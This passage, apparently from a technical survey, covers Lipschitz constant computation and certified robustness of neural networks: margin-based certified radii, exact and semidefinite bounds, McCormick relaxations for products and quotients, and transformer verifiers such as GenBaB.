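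LipSDP's 5,895 for bike sharing is invalid, and so is the 1.30 it first returned for the small wine network, where the exact constant is 1.74. A different variant gave the 1.84 in the table. Splittgerber attributes the two failures to the optimisation, but both values come from LipSDP-Network, the variant whose theorem is false, so even a perfectly converged run can return too small a number. Splittgerber used this variant for all ReLU networks unless he notes otherwise, so the 11.22 for abalone isn't a certified bound either, although it is above the exact constant.

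A ReLU version of the larger wine network is missing from the table because ExLipBaB hadn't finished after 12 hours. The results printed for it also look unreliable, since the product and the first bound are the same as those for the smaller ReLU network.

On four of the seven networks, the first bound is worse than the product of the layer norms. Three of these are MaxMin networks, and ExLipBaB's handling of undecided pairs helps explain their loose bounds. MaxMin either keeps a pair in order or swaps it, so each entry of its 2 × 2 Jacobian is 0 or 1. If the order is undecided, interval arithmetic allows all four entries to be 1 at once. That matrix has norm 2, while the true Jacobian always has norm 1. The error disappears once the search decides the order.

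Smaller regions contain fewer pieces and take less time to search. For the larger wine network with MaxMin, searching a box that extends 0.1 to either side of the origin took 5 seconds. The time rose to 40 seconds at 0.2 and 136 seconds at 0.4, and at 1 it was about the same as for searching all inputs.

ExLipBaB can also start with a lower bound, by computing the norm of the Jacobian at sampled points. On the small wine network with ReLU, five million points gave a bound of 1.68 in under 3 seconds, close to the exact constant of 1.74. Starting with this bound greatly reduced the number of regions ExLipBaB had to store, but not the number of steps. The search always splits the region with the largest upper bound, so it would never have split the regions that the lower bound let it discard.

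In another experiment, Splittgerber trained 20 small ReLU networks to compute |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Their product bounds averaged 3.12, and their exact constants averaged 1.15. Huster and colleagues had proved in 2019 that a ReLU network can't represent |x| if training keeps its product bound below 2. The exact values show that this limitation comes from the bound, since ReLU networks can learn |x| with a constant close to 1.

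The test for empty regions in Splittgerber's paper needs a correction before the result can be called exact. The test includes the boundaries of each piece, so on the running example it would accept the region where x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. This region contains only the point 0, but the method would treat it as a piece with the first neuron on and the second off, and return 2. Networks without biases are especially prone to this error, because all their neurons have an input of 0 at the origin. One remedy is to use the linear program to find a point that satisfies every inequality by a positive margin, and to discard the region if there is none.

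### Checking whether an upper bound is exact

A method can also confirm that an upper bound is exact without searching through the pieces. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, use a semidefinite program to compute an upper bound on the local constant around one input. They add constraints that describe ReLU more accurately than its slope range does. A test on the solution of the dual problem can then confirm that the bound equals the true constant. If the test fails, the bound is still valid but may be loose.

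These programs are too large to solve for networks with hundreds of ReLUs. Ebihara and colleagues therefore replace the network with a smaller one that computes exactly the same function near the chosen input. A ReLU that never switches in that region is an affine operation, so it can be merged with the layers around it.

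## Proving that a classifier's decision is stable

A classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast this gap can shrink as the input changes, so the bound and the margin together give a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the decision.

### From a margin to a radius

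Let F(x) be the vector of scores, also called logits, and let L be a bound on its Euclidean Lipschitz constant. If the input moves by δ, the score vector moves by at most L‖δ‖. The margin shrinks fastest when the winner's score falls and a rival's score rises by the same amount a. This moves the score vector by √2·a and shrinks the margin by 2a, so the margin shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The decision therefore can't change within the radius

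margin / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. If the network ends in a softmax, L only has to be a Lipschitz constant for the layers before it, because softmax never changes which class scores highest. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give the version for other norms in *Lipschitz Thinking*. If we measure both inputs and scores in the ℓp norm, 2^(1/q) replaces √2, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the factor is 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ1.

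One can also directly bound the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores. The certified radius is then the smallest value, over all rival classes, of the predicted class's margin over the rival divided by the constant for that pair. If the last layer is affine with weight matrix W, and the layers before it have a Lipschitz constant of at most M, the difference between the scores of classes i and j has a constant of at most M‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, where wᵢ and wⱼ are rows of W. This is never more than √2·M‖W‖, the value that the other method uses.

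For example, take two classes whose last-layer weights are (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), with M = 1. If the last layer receives the values (1, 2), the scores are 3 and 1, so the margin is 2. The spectral norm of the last layer is 2√2, so bounding all the scores together gives a radius of 2/(√2·2√2) = 0.5. The difference between the rows is (0, 1), which has length 1, so bounding the difference gives a radius of 2. The radii differ because both classes have the same first weight. A change in the first value shifts both scores equally and can't affect the decision, but the bound on all the scores still includes it.

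The certified radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz bound, so a loose bound shrinks the radius. Suppose a classifier chooses class A when the running example, f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), is above 1, and class B otherwise. At x = 3 the margin is 3 − 1 = 2, and the decision changes at x = 1, a distance of 2. The exact constant of 1 gives the full radius of 2. LipSDP's bound of 2 gives a radius of 1, and the product bound of 3.16 gives 0.63.

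A local Lipschitz bound works too, but only inside the region where it holds. If that region is a ball of radius r around the input, the certified radius is the smaller of r and the value from the formula.

The certificate proves that the decision is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier mislabels x, it gives the same wrong label throughout the ball. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a chosen radius.

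### Using the polyhedron around an input

A piecewise-linear classifier is affine on the polyhedron containing the input, so there is a formula for the distance to the decision boundary within that polyhedron. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) base a certificate on this formula in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*.

On this polyhedron, the input of hidden neuron j is an affine function vⱼ·z + aⱼ of the network's input z. The neuron switches at the hyperplane where this function is zero. The ℓp distance from x to that hyperplane is |vⱼ·x + aⱼ| / ‖vⱼ‖_q. The smallest of these distances over all hidden neurons is d_B, the distance from x to the polyhedron's boundary.

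The difference between the winning score and a rival's is affine as well. Dividing its value at x by the ℓq norm of its gradient gives the distance to the hyperplane where the two scores are equal. The smallest such distance over all rivals is d_D. There are two cases:

- If d_D ≤ d_B, the nearest point where the scores tie lies inside the polyhedron or on its edge. The classifier really does change its decision there, so d_D is the exact distance to the decision boundary.
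- If d_B < d_D, the decision is constant within distance d_B. Beyond that the formula for d_D no longer applies, so d_B is only a lower bound.

In the classifier built from the running example, x = 3 lies in the piece x ≥ 0. The edge of that piece is 3 away and the decision boundary is 2 away, so the radius of 2 is exact. At x = 0.2, the edge is 0.2 away, so this method certifies a radius of only 0.2, although the decision boundary is 0.8 away.

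The formula for d_D resembles a margin certificate, but it uses the slope at x, whereas a global Lipschitz certificate has to use the largest slope of any piece. The proof therefore holds only within the polyhedron that contains x. In normally trained networks, the polyhedra are so small that the guarantee is of little practical use, so Croce and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes both the polyhedron's edge and the decision boundary away from each training input. On some datasets, their method then finds the exact distance to the decision boundary for up to 99 per cent of test inputs. Enlarging the polyhedra also makes the classifier closer to affine, which limits what it can learn.

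GeoCert, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis published in 2019, continues past the edge. It keeps a list of the faces it has found, sorted by their distance from x, and repeatedly takes the nearest one. If that face is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the exact radius and the search ends. Otherwise GeoCert crosses the face and adds the faces of the polyhedron on the other side to the list. At x = 0.2 in the example, it first crosses the edge at 0 and finds no decision boundary behind it. The nearest remaining face is the decision boundary at 1, so the exact radius is 0.8.

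GeoCert can't miss a boundary point closer to x than the one it returns. The straight segment from x to such a point would cross only faces nearer to x than the point is, so the search would already have crossed them. For the same reason, the distance from x to the next face on the list is a valid certificate if the search stops early. But finding the distance to a face requires solving a small optimisation problem, because the nearest point of its hyperplane may lie outside the face. The search may also have to cross a very large number of polyhedra.

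### Robust points that a Lipschitz certificate misses

Even with the exact Lipschitz constant, a margin certificate can fail on points that are far enough from the decision boundary. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proves that for some decision boundaries this happens in every piecewise-linear network that produces them. The argument, for Euclidean distance and a radius ε, runs as follows:

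1. The certificate covers the points where the margin is at least ε times the Lipschitz constant K. The edge of the certified region is therefore a level set of the margin, the set where it equals εK.
2. The margin of a piecewise-linear network is itself piecewise linear, because it is the smallest of several piecewise-linear differences. Its level sets consist of finitely many flat pieces.
3. Some piecewise-linear networks have a decision boundary with a corner. For example, max(x, y) = 0 consists of two half-lines that meet at the origin.
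4. Where both x and y are positive, the nearest point of this boundary is the origin. The points at distance exactly ε therefore form an arc, x² + y² = ε².
5. Finitely many flat pieces can't form an arc, so the certified region and the truly robust region differ. Since the certificate is sound, it must miss some robust points.

The certified radius can be smaller than the distance to the decision boundary even when the Lipschitz bound is exact. For example, the function max(x, y) has Lipschitz constant 1, and a MaxMin network can compute it with a product bound of exactly 1. At the point (0.8, 0.8) the margin is 0.8, so the certified radius is 0.8, but the distance to the boundary is √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13.

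The gap widens in higher dimensions. For the maximum of d inputs, Leino considers the cube in which every input lies between 0 and ε. The certificate covers no point in this cube, although every point more than ε from the corner at the origin is far enough from the decision boundary. These points fill 21 per cent of the cube in two dimensions and 99.75 per cent in ten.

The problem remains with a local Lipschitz constant. A piecewise-linear network has finitely many slopes, so its local constant takes finitely many values. If the constant stays the same along the arc, the argument about level sets still applies. If it jumps, two neighbouring points have almost the same margin but different constants, and the one with the larger constant gets too small a radius.

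The theorem leaves several ways out:

- **More neurons.** The theorem says that some robust points go uncertified, but they need not be points that matter. A larger network can approximate the arc with many short pieces. Leino trained MaxMin networks on points placed around a right-angled corner, with 2, 20 and 200 hidden neurons. Only the largest certified nearly all the points, although two neurons are enough to produce the ideal decision boundary.
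- **Curved functions.** If the score equals the distance to the decision boundary, its Lipschitz constant is 1 and the certificate is exact everywhere. Leino uses this construction to prove that every decision boundary of a Lipschitz classifier has some implementation with exact certificates. The proof doesn't show how to train one.
- **Other certificates.** GeoCert and mixed-integer programs can certify every robust point of a piecewise-linear network, because they don't rely on a level set of the margin. Their running time can be exponential.
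- **Other norms.** In the ℓ∞ norm, the points at a fixed distance from a corner form flat pieces too. For max(x, y), the ℓ∞ distance from (0.8, 0.8) to the boundary is 0.8, exactly what the certificate gives.

### The absolute value and the case against ReLU

Some training methods keep the norm of every layer at or below 1, so that the product bound is at most 1. A ReLU network trained this way can't compute |x|, even though the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. Huster and colleagues (2018) and Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) made this limitation a standard objection to ReLU in certified networks.

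A ReLU network whose layers all have norm at most 1 cannot compute |x|. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, and the output can only change this fast if no layer shortens the vector of changes. A ReLU that is off replaces its change with 0, so every neuron whose input changes with x must be on, for both negative and positive x. No ReLU then switches between on and off, so the network is affine and has the same slope everywhere.

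The usual ReLU formula, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two weight matrices of norm √2, so its product bound is 2. No network with one hidden layer can compute |x| with a smaller product bound, and in the ℓ∞ norm no network of any depth can. In the Euclidean norm, deeper networks can go somewhat lower. For example, adding a 25-degree rotation and a second ReLU layer, with suitable output weights, gives |x| with a product bound of 1.77.

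Sorting activations avoid this loss. The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2. Both layers have norm 1, so the product bound is 1.

Brau and colleagues report that Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate every Lipschitz function. The proof covers only the ℓ∞ norm, and extending it to the Euclidean norm is not straightforward.

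Splittgerber's experiment with |x| showed that this limitation comes from the product bound. LipSDP avoids it and certifies a Lipschitz constant of 1 for |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), since with both multipliers equal to 1 its inequality reduces to (d − e₁ + e₂)² ≥ 0. A residual connection also solves the problem, because the layer x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x| and belongs to the family x − (2/‖W‖²)W ReLU(Wᵀx + b), whose members have a constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Murari and colleagues that residual ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate every real-valued function with constant 1 on a bounded, closed set.

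### Training for larger radii

Tsuzuku and colleagues build the certificate into training by choosing a target radius c and adding √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss. The loss on an input is then low only if the correct class wins by enough to certify radius c. Training can reduce the loss by widening the margin or by lowering L.

On a small convolutional network, certified training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. That is larger than the median change an attack needed on the ordinarily trained network, which was 0.97. Tsuzuku and colleagues also estimated why the ordinary network's certified radius was so small. Its Lipschitz bound was about 40 times the largest gradient they found, while using a local constant instead of a global one would have increased the radius by a factor of only 1.13. After certified training, these factors were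 1.42 and 1.02. Since the largest gradient found is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the factors of 40 and 1.42 may overstate how loose the bounds are.

*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), uses a local bound during training. For each training image, the method uses interval arithmetic to find ReLUs that output zero for every input within the target radius. Because these outputs are constant, it deletes the corresponding rows and columns from the weight matrices, then multiplies the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the local bound is never larger than the global bound, which is the product of the full matrices' norms.

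Huang and colleagues cap each ReLU at a learned maximum to get more constant neurons, since a neuron whose input stays above the cap is also constant. They clip the outputs of MaxMin in a similar way and add a penalty that pushes neurons into their constant ranges. After training, more than 45 per cent of the rows and columns can be removed. However, the matrix norms must be computed separately for each input, whereas a global bound is computed once for the whole network.

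On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, their networks reached a certified accuracy of 54.3 per cent with ReLU and 60.7 per cent with MaxMin, at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this radius allows one colour value to change by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 to change by about 0.65 of a step each.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Most recent networks limit the global Lipschitz constant by design. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, and updates them so that they stay orthogonal up to small numerical errors. It replaces convolution with a one-pixel shift of some channels, and its activation takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest unchanged. The MaxMin activation is the same operation up to a rotation, since for each pair of entries a and b it keeps a + b and replaces a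 − b with its absolute value.

This table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a Lipschitz-limited convolutional network from 2025. "Generated images" means that the training set also contained images made by a diffusion model. All accuracies are percentages:

| Data | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
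| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | no | 41.2 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
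| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | not reported |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported |

On CIFAR-10, much of LipNeXt's advantage at a radius of 36/255 comes from its size. With 64 million parameters and no generated images in training, it certifies 71.2 per cent of images, only 0.6 points more than BRONet. Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 points on ImageNet at this radius, but this comparison covers only networks trained without generated images. BRONet trained with generated images is half a point behind LipNeXt. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt certifies 22.4 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with 14.2 per cent for an older network with 51 million parameters.

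LipNeXt's last pooling step takes the square root of a sum of squares, so the network isn't piecewise linear and Leino's theorem doesn't apply to it. Hu and colleagues chose this step to keep the Lipschitz constant at 1. They also train in low-precision arithmetic, so their certificates depend on rounding errors as well as on the theorem.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing as the other leading approach for Euclidean distance. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and lets the classifier vote. If p is the probability that a class wins a vote, and Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then Ψ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ as a function of the input. For the two leading classes, with probabilities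 p_A and p_B, the certified radius is therefore

(σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The bound on the Lipschitz constant depends only on the noise, so the original classifier may contain any layer, including one with no finite constant. But the certificate covers the voting classifier, not the original. It also holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the probabilities are estimated by sampling.

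## Multiplying and dividing computed values

Randomised smoothing works with any layers, but a certificate for the classifier itself has to account for every operation inside it. Most of the methods described so far have no rule for multiplying two values that both depend on the input, or for dividing one such value by another. Attention layers in transformers do both, and layer normalisation also divides. The proofs fail for different reasons, but nearly all the remedies start by proving a range for each value.

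### How steep products and quotients are

The product xy has Lipschitz constant √2·B in the Euclidean norm on the square where both factors lie between −B and B, because its gradient (y, x) is longest at the corners. The constant is 2B if we measure the input in the ℓ∞ norm and B if we use the ℓ1 norm. The product has no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole plane in any of these norms.

A product has no finite global Lipschitz constant if only one factor is bounded. If y stays between −1 and 1 but x is unbounded, changing y by 0.01 changes the product by 0.01·x, which can be arbitrarily large. Sometimes the network's activations bound both factors. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, compute sigmoid(x)·tanh(y), where both factors lie between −1 and 1 for every input and the global Euclidean constant is 1. LSTMs also compute sigmoid(x)·y, which has no finite global constant because y is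 unbounded.

The gradient of x/y is (1/y, −x/y²). If |x| ≤ B and y ≥ m for some positive m, the largest possible norm is

√(m² + B²)/m².

If |x| ≤ B and y ≥ m > 0, the quotient x/y has Lipschitz constant √(B² + m²)/m² in the Euclidean norm. For B = 1, this is about 100.5 when m = 0.1 and about 10,000 when m = 0.01, because the constant grows roughly with 1/m² when m is small. The bound on x is needed as well as the one on y, because the slope with respect to y is proportional to x.

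### Where each proof breaks

If we multiply the two neurons of the running example instead of subtracting them, we get

g(x) = ReLU(2x) · ReLU(x),

which equals 2x² for x ≥ 0 and 0 for x < 0. Its slope for positive x is 4x, so its constant on [−1, 1] is 4, and it has no finite global constant.

**The product of layer norms** needs a finite constant for every layer. Without bounds on its inputs, multiplication has no finite constant, so the whole bound is infinite. On [−1, 1] the two neurons' outputs lie in [0, 2] and [0, 1], where multiplication has constant √(2² + 1²) = √5. The map from x to the two outputs also has constant √5, so the layer product is 5. Bounding the two terms of the product rule separately gives a tighter bound. The outputs change by at most 2 and 1 per unit of x, and their values are at most 2 and 1, so the slope of their product is at most 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, which is the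 exact Lipschitz constant.

**Semidefinite programs** such as LipSDP work only with changes, but the change in a product is

x₁y₁ − x₂y₂ = x₁(y₁ − y₂) + y₂(x₁ − x₂).

The coefficients x₁ and y₂ are values, and LipSDP's matrix contains no values. Over the whole plane, x₁ and y₂ can take any values even when the two changes are fixed, so if either change is nonzero, the product can change by any amount. An inequality that holds for every such case puts no limit on the output, so no quadratic constraint can make the global method work for products.

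With ranges, a useful constraint does exist. Write Δx, Δy and e for the changes in x, y and xy. If |x| ≤ X and |y| ≤ Y, then |e| ≤ Y|Δx| + X|Δy|, so

e² ≤ 2Y²(Δx)² + 2X²(Δy)².

This inequality contains only changes, and a semidefinite program can use it alongside the ReLU constraints. For g on [−1, 1], it gives e² ≤ 2(2d)² + 8d² = 16d², where d is the change in the network's input. Taking square roots gives the exact Lipschitz constant, 4.

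The constraint gives a loose bound when the ranges lie far from zero. For x and y between 9 and 11, the function xy − 10x − 10y has Lipschitz constant √2, because it equals (x − 10)(y − 10) − 100. The constraint doesn't account for this cancellation when applied to x and y, but it gives √2 when applied to x − 10 and y − 10. Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local already computes a range for every neuron, which this kind of constraint would need. However, their theorem assumes that activations act on one value at a time, so adding a product to the program would require extending the proof.

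**Exact methods** rely on a finite list of affine pieces, which a product doesn't have. Splittgerber's search stops dividing a region once the network is affine there, but if the gradient of xy varies over a region, no amount of dividing will make the network affine on all the pieces. A similar search with a rule for products could still narrow the gap between its upper and lower bounds and stop when they are close enough.

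LipMIP's mixed-integer linear program can encode the product of a derivative and a ReLU's slope because the slope is 0 or 1. It can't exactly encode v = xy when x and y are both continuous, because that constraint is bilinear (linear in each factor but not in both together). Backpropagating through the multiplication adds more bilinear terms, since it multiplies the incoming derivative by x and by y. A solver that accepts non-convex quadratic constraints can handle all these terms, but the resulting problems are harder to solve than mixed-integer linear programs of the same size.

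**Polynomial methods** can express multiplication and division most easily. A product is the polynomial equation w = xy, and a quotient is wy = x with a positive lower bound on y. However, these operations raise the degree of the polynomials. The gradient of the original running example has degree one in the two ReLU slopes, s₁ and s₂. The gradient of g is 4x·s₁s₂, which has degree three in the input x and the slopes. LiPopt already runs out of memory on moderately sized networks at low degrees. The domain must also be bounded, because 4x·s₁s₂ has no maximum when x is unbounded.

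### Four planes around a product

Suppose an earlier step has proved that x lies in [l, u] and y lies in [p, q]. Then x − l, u − x, y − p and q − y are all non-negative, and so are their products. Multiplying out four of these products gives two planes below xy and two above it:

| Non-negative product | Resulting bound |
|---|---|
| (x − l)(y − p) | xy ≥ px + ly − lp |
| (u − x)(q − y) | xy ≥ qx + uy − uq |
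| (x − l)(q − y) | xy ≤ qx + ly − lq |
| (u − x)(y − p) | xy ≤ px + uy − up |

Optimisation researchers call these the McCormick planes. They are one kind of McCormick relaxation, and JuliaHub's *Currently supported operators* lists the functions that one general-purpose library can relax this way.

On the unit square, where both factors lie between 0 and 1, the planes give the bounds xy ≥ 0, xy ≥ x + y − 1, xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y. At the centre, xy is 1/4, both lower planes are 0 and both upper planes are 1/2. The distance from xy to the nearer plane on either side is therefore 1/4, which is the largest it gets anywhere in the square. On a general box, the largest distance is a quarter of the product of the two widths, so halving one range halves that distance and halving both divides it by four. Errors in a dot product can add up, so one with 64 terms, each on the unit square, can be off by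 16.

No convex relaxation is tighter for the same ranges of x and y. The four planes are the faces of a tetrahedron whose vertices are the points on the graph of xy at the corners of the box. Any convex set that contains the graph contains these vertices, so it contains the whole tetrahedron.

LipMIP uses these same four planes to bound the product of a ReLU slope a, between 0 and 1, and a derivative J, between L and U. The upper and lower planes meet where a is 0 or 1, so the bounds are exact for ReLU, but they leave a gap when both factors are continuous.

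### Choosing between the planes

A linear program can use all four planes at once. CROWN-style bound propagation carries only one lower and one upper plane through the network, so it requires choosing one of each.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, derive the planes by minimising the volume between the plane and the graph. The difference between xy and any plane is smallest at a corner of the box, so they only need to check the four corners. The two lower planes leave the same volume, and so do the two upper ones. Shi and colleagues use the planes from the first and third rows of the table.

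Although their volumes are equal, one of the two planes can give a tighter bound than the other inside a network, because later layers add other terms. On the unit square, the lower plane 0 gives the exact minimum of xy, which is 0, while x + y − 1 gives −1. For xy − x − y, the plane x + y − 1 gives the exact minimum, which is −1, while the plane 0 gives −2.

A weighted average of the two lower planes can give a tighter bound than either plane alone. On the unit square, the true minimum of xy − (x + y)/2 is −1/2. Replacing xy with either lower plane, 0 or x + y − 1, gives a bound of −1, but replacing it with their average, (x + y − 1)/2, gives −1/2. Any weighted average of two valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so a program can adjust the weight to tighten the final bound while keeping it sound. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi,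 Jin and colleagues, 2024) does this for each multiplication, with separate weights for the lower and upper planes.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the same kind of mixture differently. The higher of two lower planes A and B is A + ReLU(B − A), and the lower of two upper planes has a similar formula. Keeping these formulas exactly would make the number of planes grow exponentially as the bounds pass through further operations, but verifiers can already bound a ReLU with lines. Replacing ReLU(B − A) with the lower line α(B − A), for an α between 0 and 1, gives (1 − α)A + αB.

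Their method, BuFFeT, has two versions. One picks a plane by a quick rule based on the range of the ReLU's input, and the other searches for good values of α with a standard optimiser and stops as soon as it can certify the transformer's decision. They tested both on ten sentiment classifiers, with 140 verification tasks for each, and report tighter results than with the 2020 planes on most tasks. The optimising version tightened the results more but took somewhat longer.

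The second pair of planes holds only inside the box, although Liu and colleagues state in their lemma that it holds for all real values. For the unit square, for example, one of the planes would require 0 ≥ 2 + 0 − 1 at the point (2, 0), which is false. The planes are therefore correct only if the ranges from the earlier layers are correct.

### Division through the reciprocal

A quotient x/y is the product of x and 1/y. If y lies in [p, q] with p > 0, the reciprocal is convex, so the straight line between the two ends of its graph lies above it and any tangent lies below it. Shi and colleagues use the tangent at the midpoint in their 2020 paper. For m = (p + q)/2, this gives

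2/m − y/m² ≤ 1/y ≤ (p + q − y)/(pq).

The next step applies the four planes to x and 1/y, where 1/y lies in [1/q, 1/p]. It then replaces 1/y in each plane with one of the two lines. An upper bound uses the upper line if the coefficient of 1/y is positive and the lower line if it is negative. A lower bound reverses this choice.

For x in [0, 1] and y in [1, 2], the bounds on the reciprocal are 4/3 − 4y/9 and (3 − y)/2, and the bounds on the quotient are

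x/2 ≤ x/y, and x − 4y/9 + 1/3 ≤ x/y,
x/y ≤ x, and x/y ≤ (x − y)/2 + 1.

At the centre, where x/y is 1/3, they allow values between 1/4 and 1/2.

The lines bounding 1/y are much looser near zero. For y in [0.1, 1], the lower line, which is the tangent at the midpoint, is about 3.3 at y = 0.1, where 1/y is 10. The upper line is about 4.7 too high at y ≈ 0.32. A verifier therefore needs a good lower limit on the denominator, not just a proof that it is positive.

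Bounding x/y directly with planes is harder than bounding a product, because checking a plane at the corners of the input range is enough for a product but not for a quotient. For example, when x and y are both between 1 and 2, the plane 1.38 − 0.44y lies on or below x/y at all four corners, but at x = 1 and y = 1.5 it is 0.72, above the true value of 0.67. Shi and colleagues give this difficulty as their reason for using the reciprocal. Their claim is correct, but the numbers in their own example don't demonstrate it, because the gap there is smallest at a corner.

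The computed lower bound on a denominator can also be zero or negative, even when the denominator itself is always positive. The softmax denominator is a sum of exponentials, and a tangent line that bounds an exponential from below can cross zero. On [0, 4], the tangent to eˣ at the midpoint is e²(x − 1), which is about −7.4 at x = 0. If a verifier used this tangent as its lower bound, the denominator's computed range would include zero and the reciprocal would have no finite bound.

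The tangent to eˣ at d stays positive from the left end l onwards only if d < l + 1. Shi and colleagues therefore move the point of contact to l + 0.99 whenever the midpoint is further right. In the example, the lower bound at x = 0 is then 0.027, so the upper bound on the reciprocal is 37, although eˣ is at least 1 on this range. A program can avoid this looseness by also computing the plain interval [e⁰, e⁴] and keeping the tighter bound.

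### Tools that bound outputs

In 2020, Shi and colleagues published what was, to their knowledge, the first verifier for transformers. They trained small sentiment classifiers with up to three layers and no division in layer normalisation, then computed how far the vector representing one word can move before the decision might change. The table gives these certified Euclidean distances, averaged over ten test sentences from each dataset. The last column gives the distance to the nearest real word that does change the decision.

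| Data and layers | Intervals | Linear bounds | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 layers | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 layers | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer shrinks the interval certificate by a factor of at least 300, but the linear certificate by a factor of less than 4. The planes used in the linear method let later terms cancel, as linear relaxations of activations do, while intervals do not allow this cancellation. The linear certificates still weaken with depth. Shi and colleagues considered large pretrained models such as BERT too hard to verify tightly at the time.

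In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, another verifier for transformers. It uses abstract interpretation, which passes whole sets of values through the network. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), this approach makes two improvements: it reduces the number of auxiliary variables that describe the sets, and it uses the fact that softmax weights sum to 1.

GenBaB, the 2024 method of Shi, Jin and colleagues, adds branching. It splits the range of a value that enters a nonlinear operation, computes new planes on each part and keeps splitting the cases it can't yet verify. For a single product, the midpoint is the best place to split because it minimises the total volume between the upper and lower planes. But in an LSTM the same value can enter both a multiplication and a tanh, and the best point for the two together may be elsewhere. GenBaB computes a table of good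 splitting points once per model, before verification starts. This took about 12 minutes for the vision transformers in the experiments.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, whose operations include products, quotients, squares, square roots and exponentials. Each pixel value could change by 1/255. The table counts the images for which each method proved that the decision is stable:

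| Layers and heads | DeepT | No branching | Branching on ReLU only | GenBaB | Images left after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Branching makes a large difference, but nearly all of it comes from branching on ReLUs. Also splitting the inputs of products and other operations verifies only one or two more images per model. DeepT's scores look worse than its general performance because Shi and colleagues removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, and DeepT might have verified many of those.

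LSTMs are a better test of branching on other operations because they contain sigmoid, tanh and products but no ReLU. On two CIFAR-10 LSTMs, branching raised the number of verified images from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14, out of 100 each. On an MNIST LSTM, it raised the number from 82 to 84, where at most 98 were possible. The splits cover activations as well as products, so the results don't show how much splitting products helps on its own.

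GenBaB is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN, which is built on the library auto_LiRPA. The library automatically derives linear bounds for computations written in PyTorch by combining a rule for each operation, so users don't have to work out the planes for a whole network by hand. According to auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators*, users have to write a new class containing the bounding rules for any operation the library lacks. TorchLean's *NN.MLTheory.CROWN.Operators.Arithmetic* documents similar rules for the proof assistant Lean, including interval and linear rules for the reciprocal.

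### From outputs to derivatives

The results above all concern outputs. They can certify a classifier's decision, but they don't give a Lipschitz constant, because the planes, like the lines around an activation, don't bound the slope.

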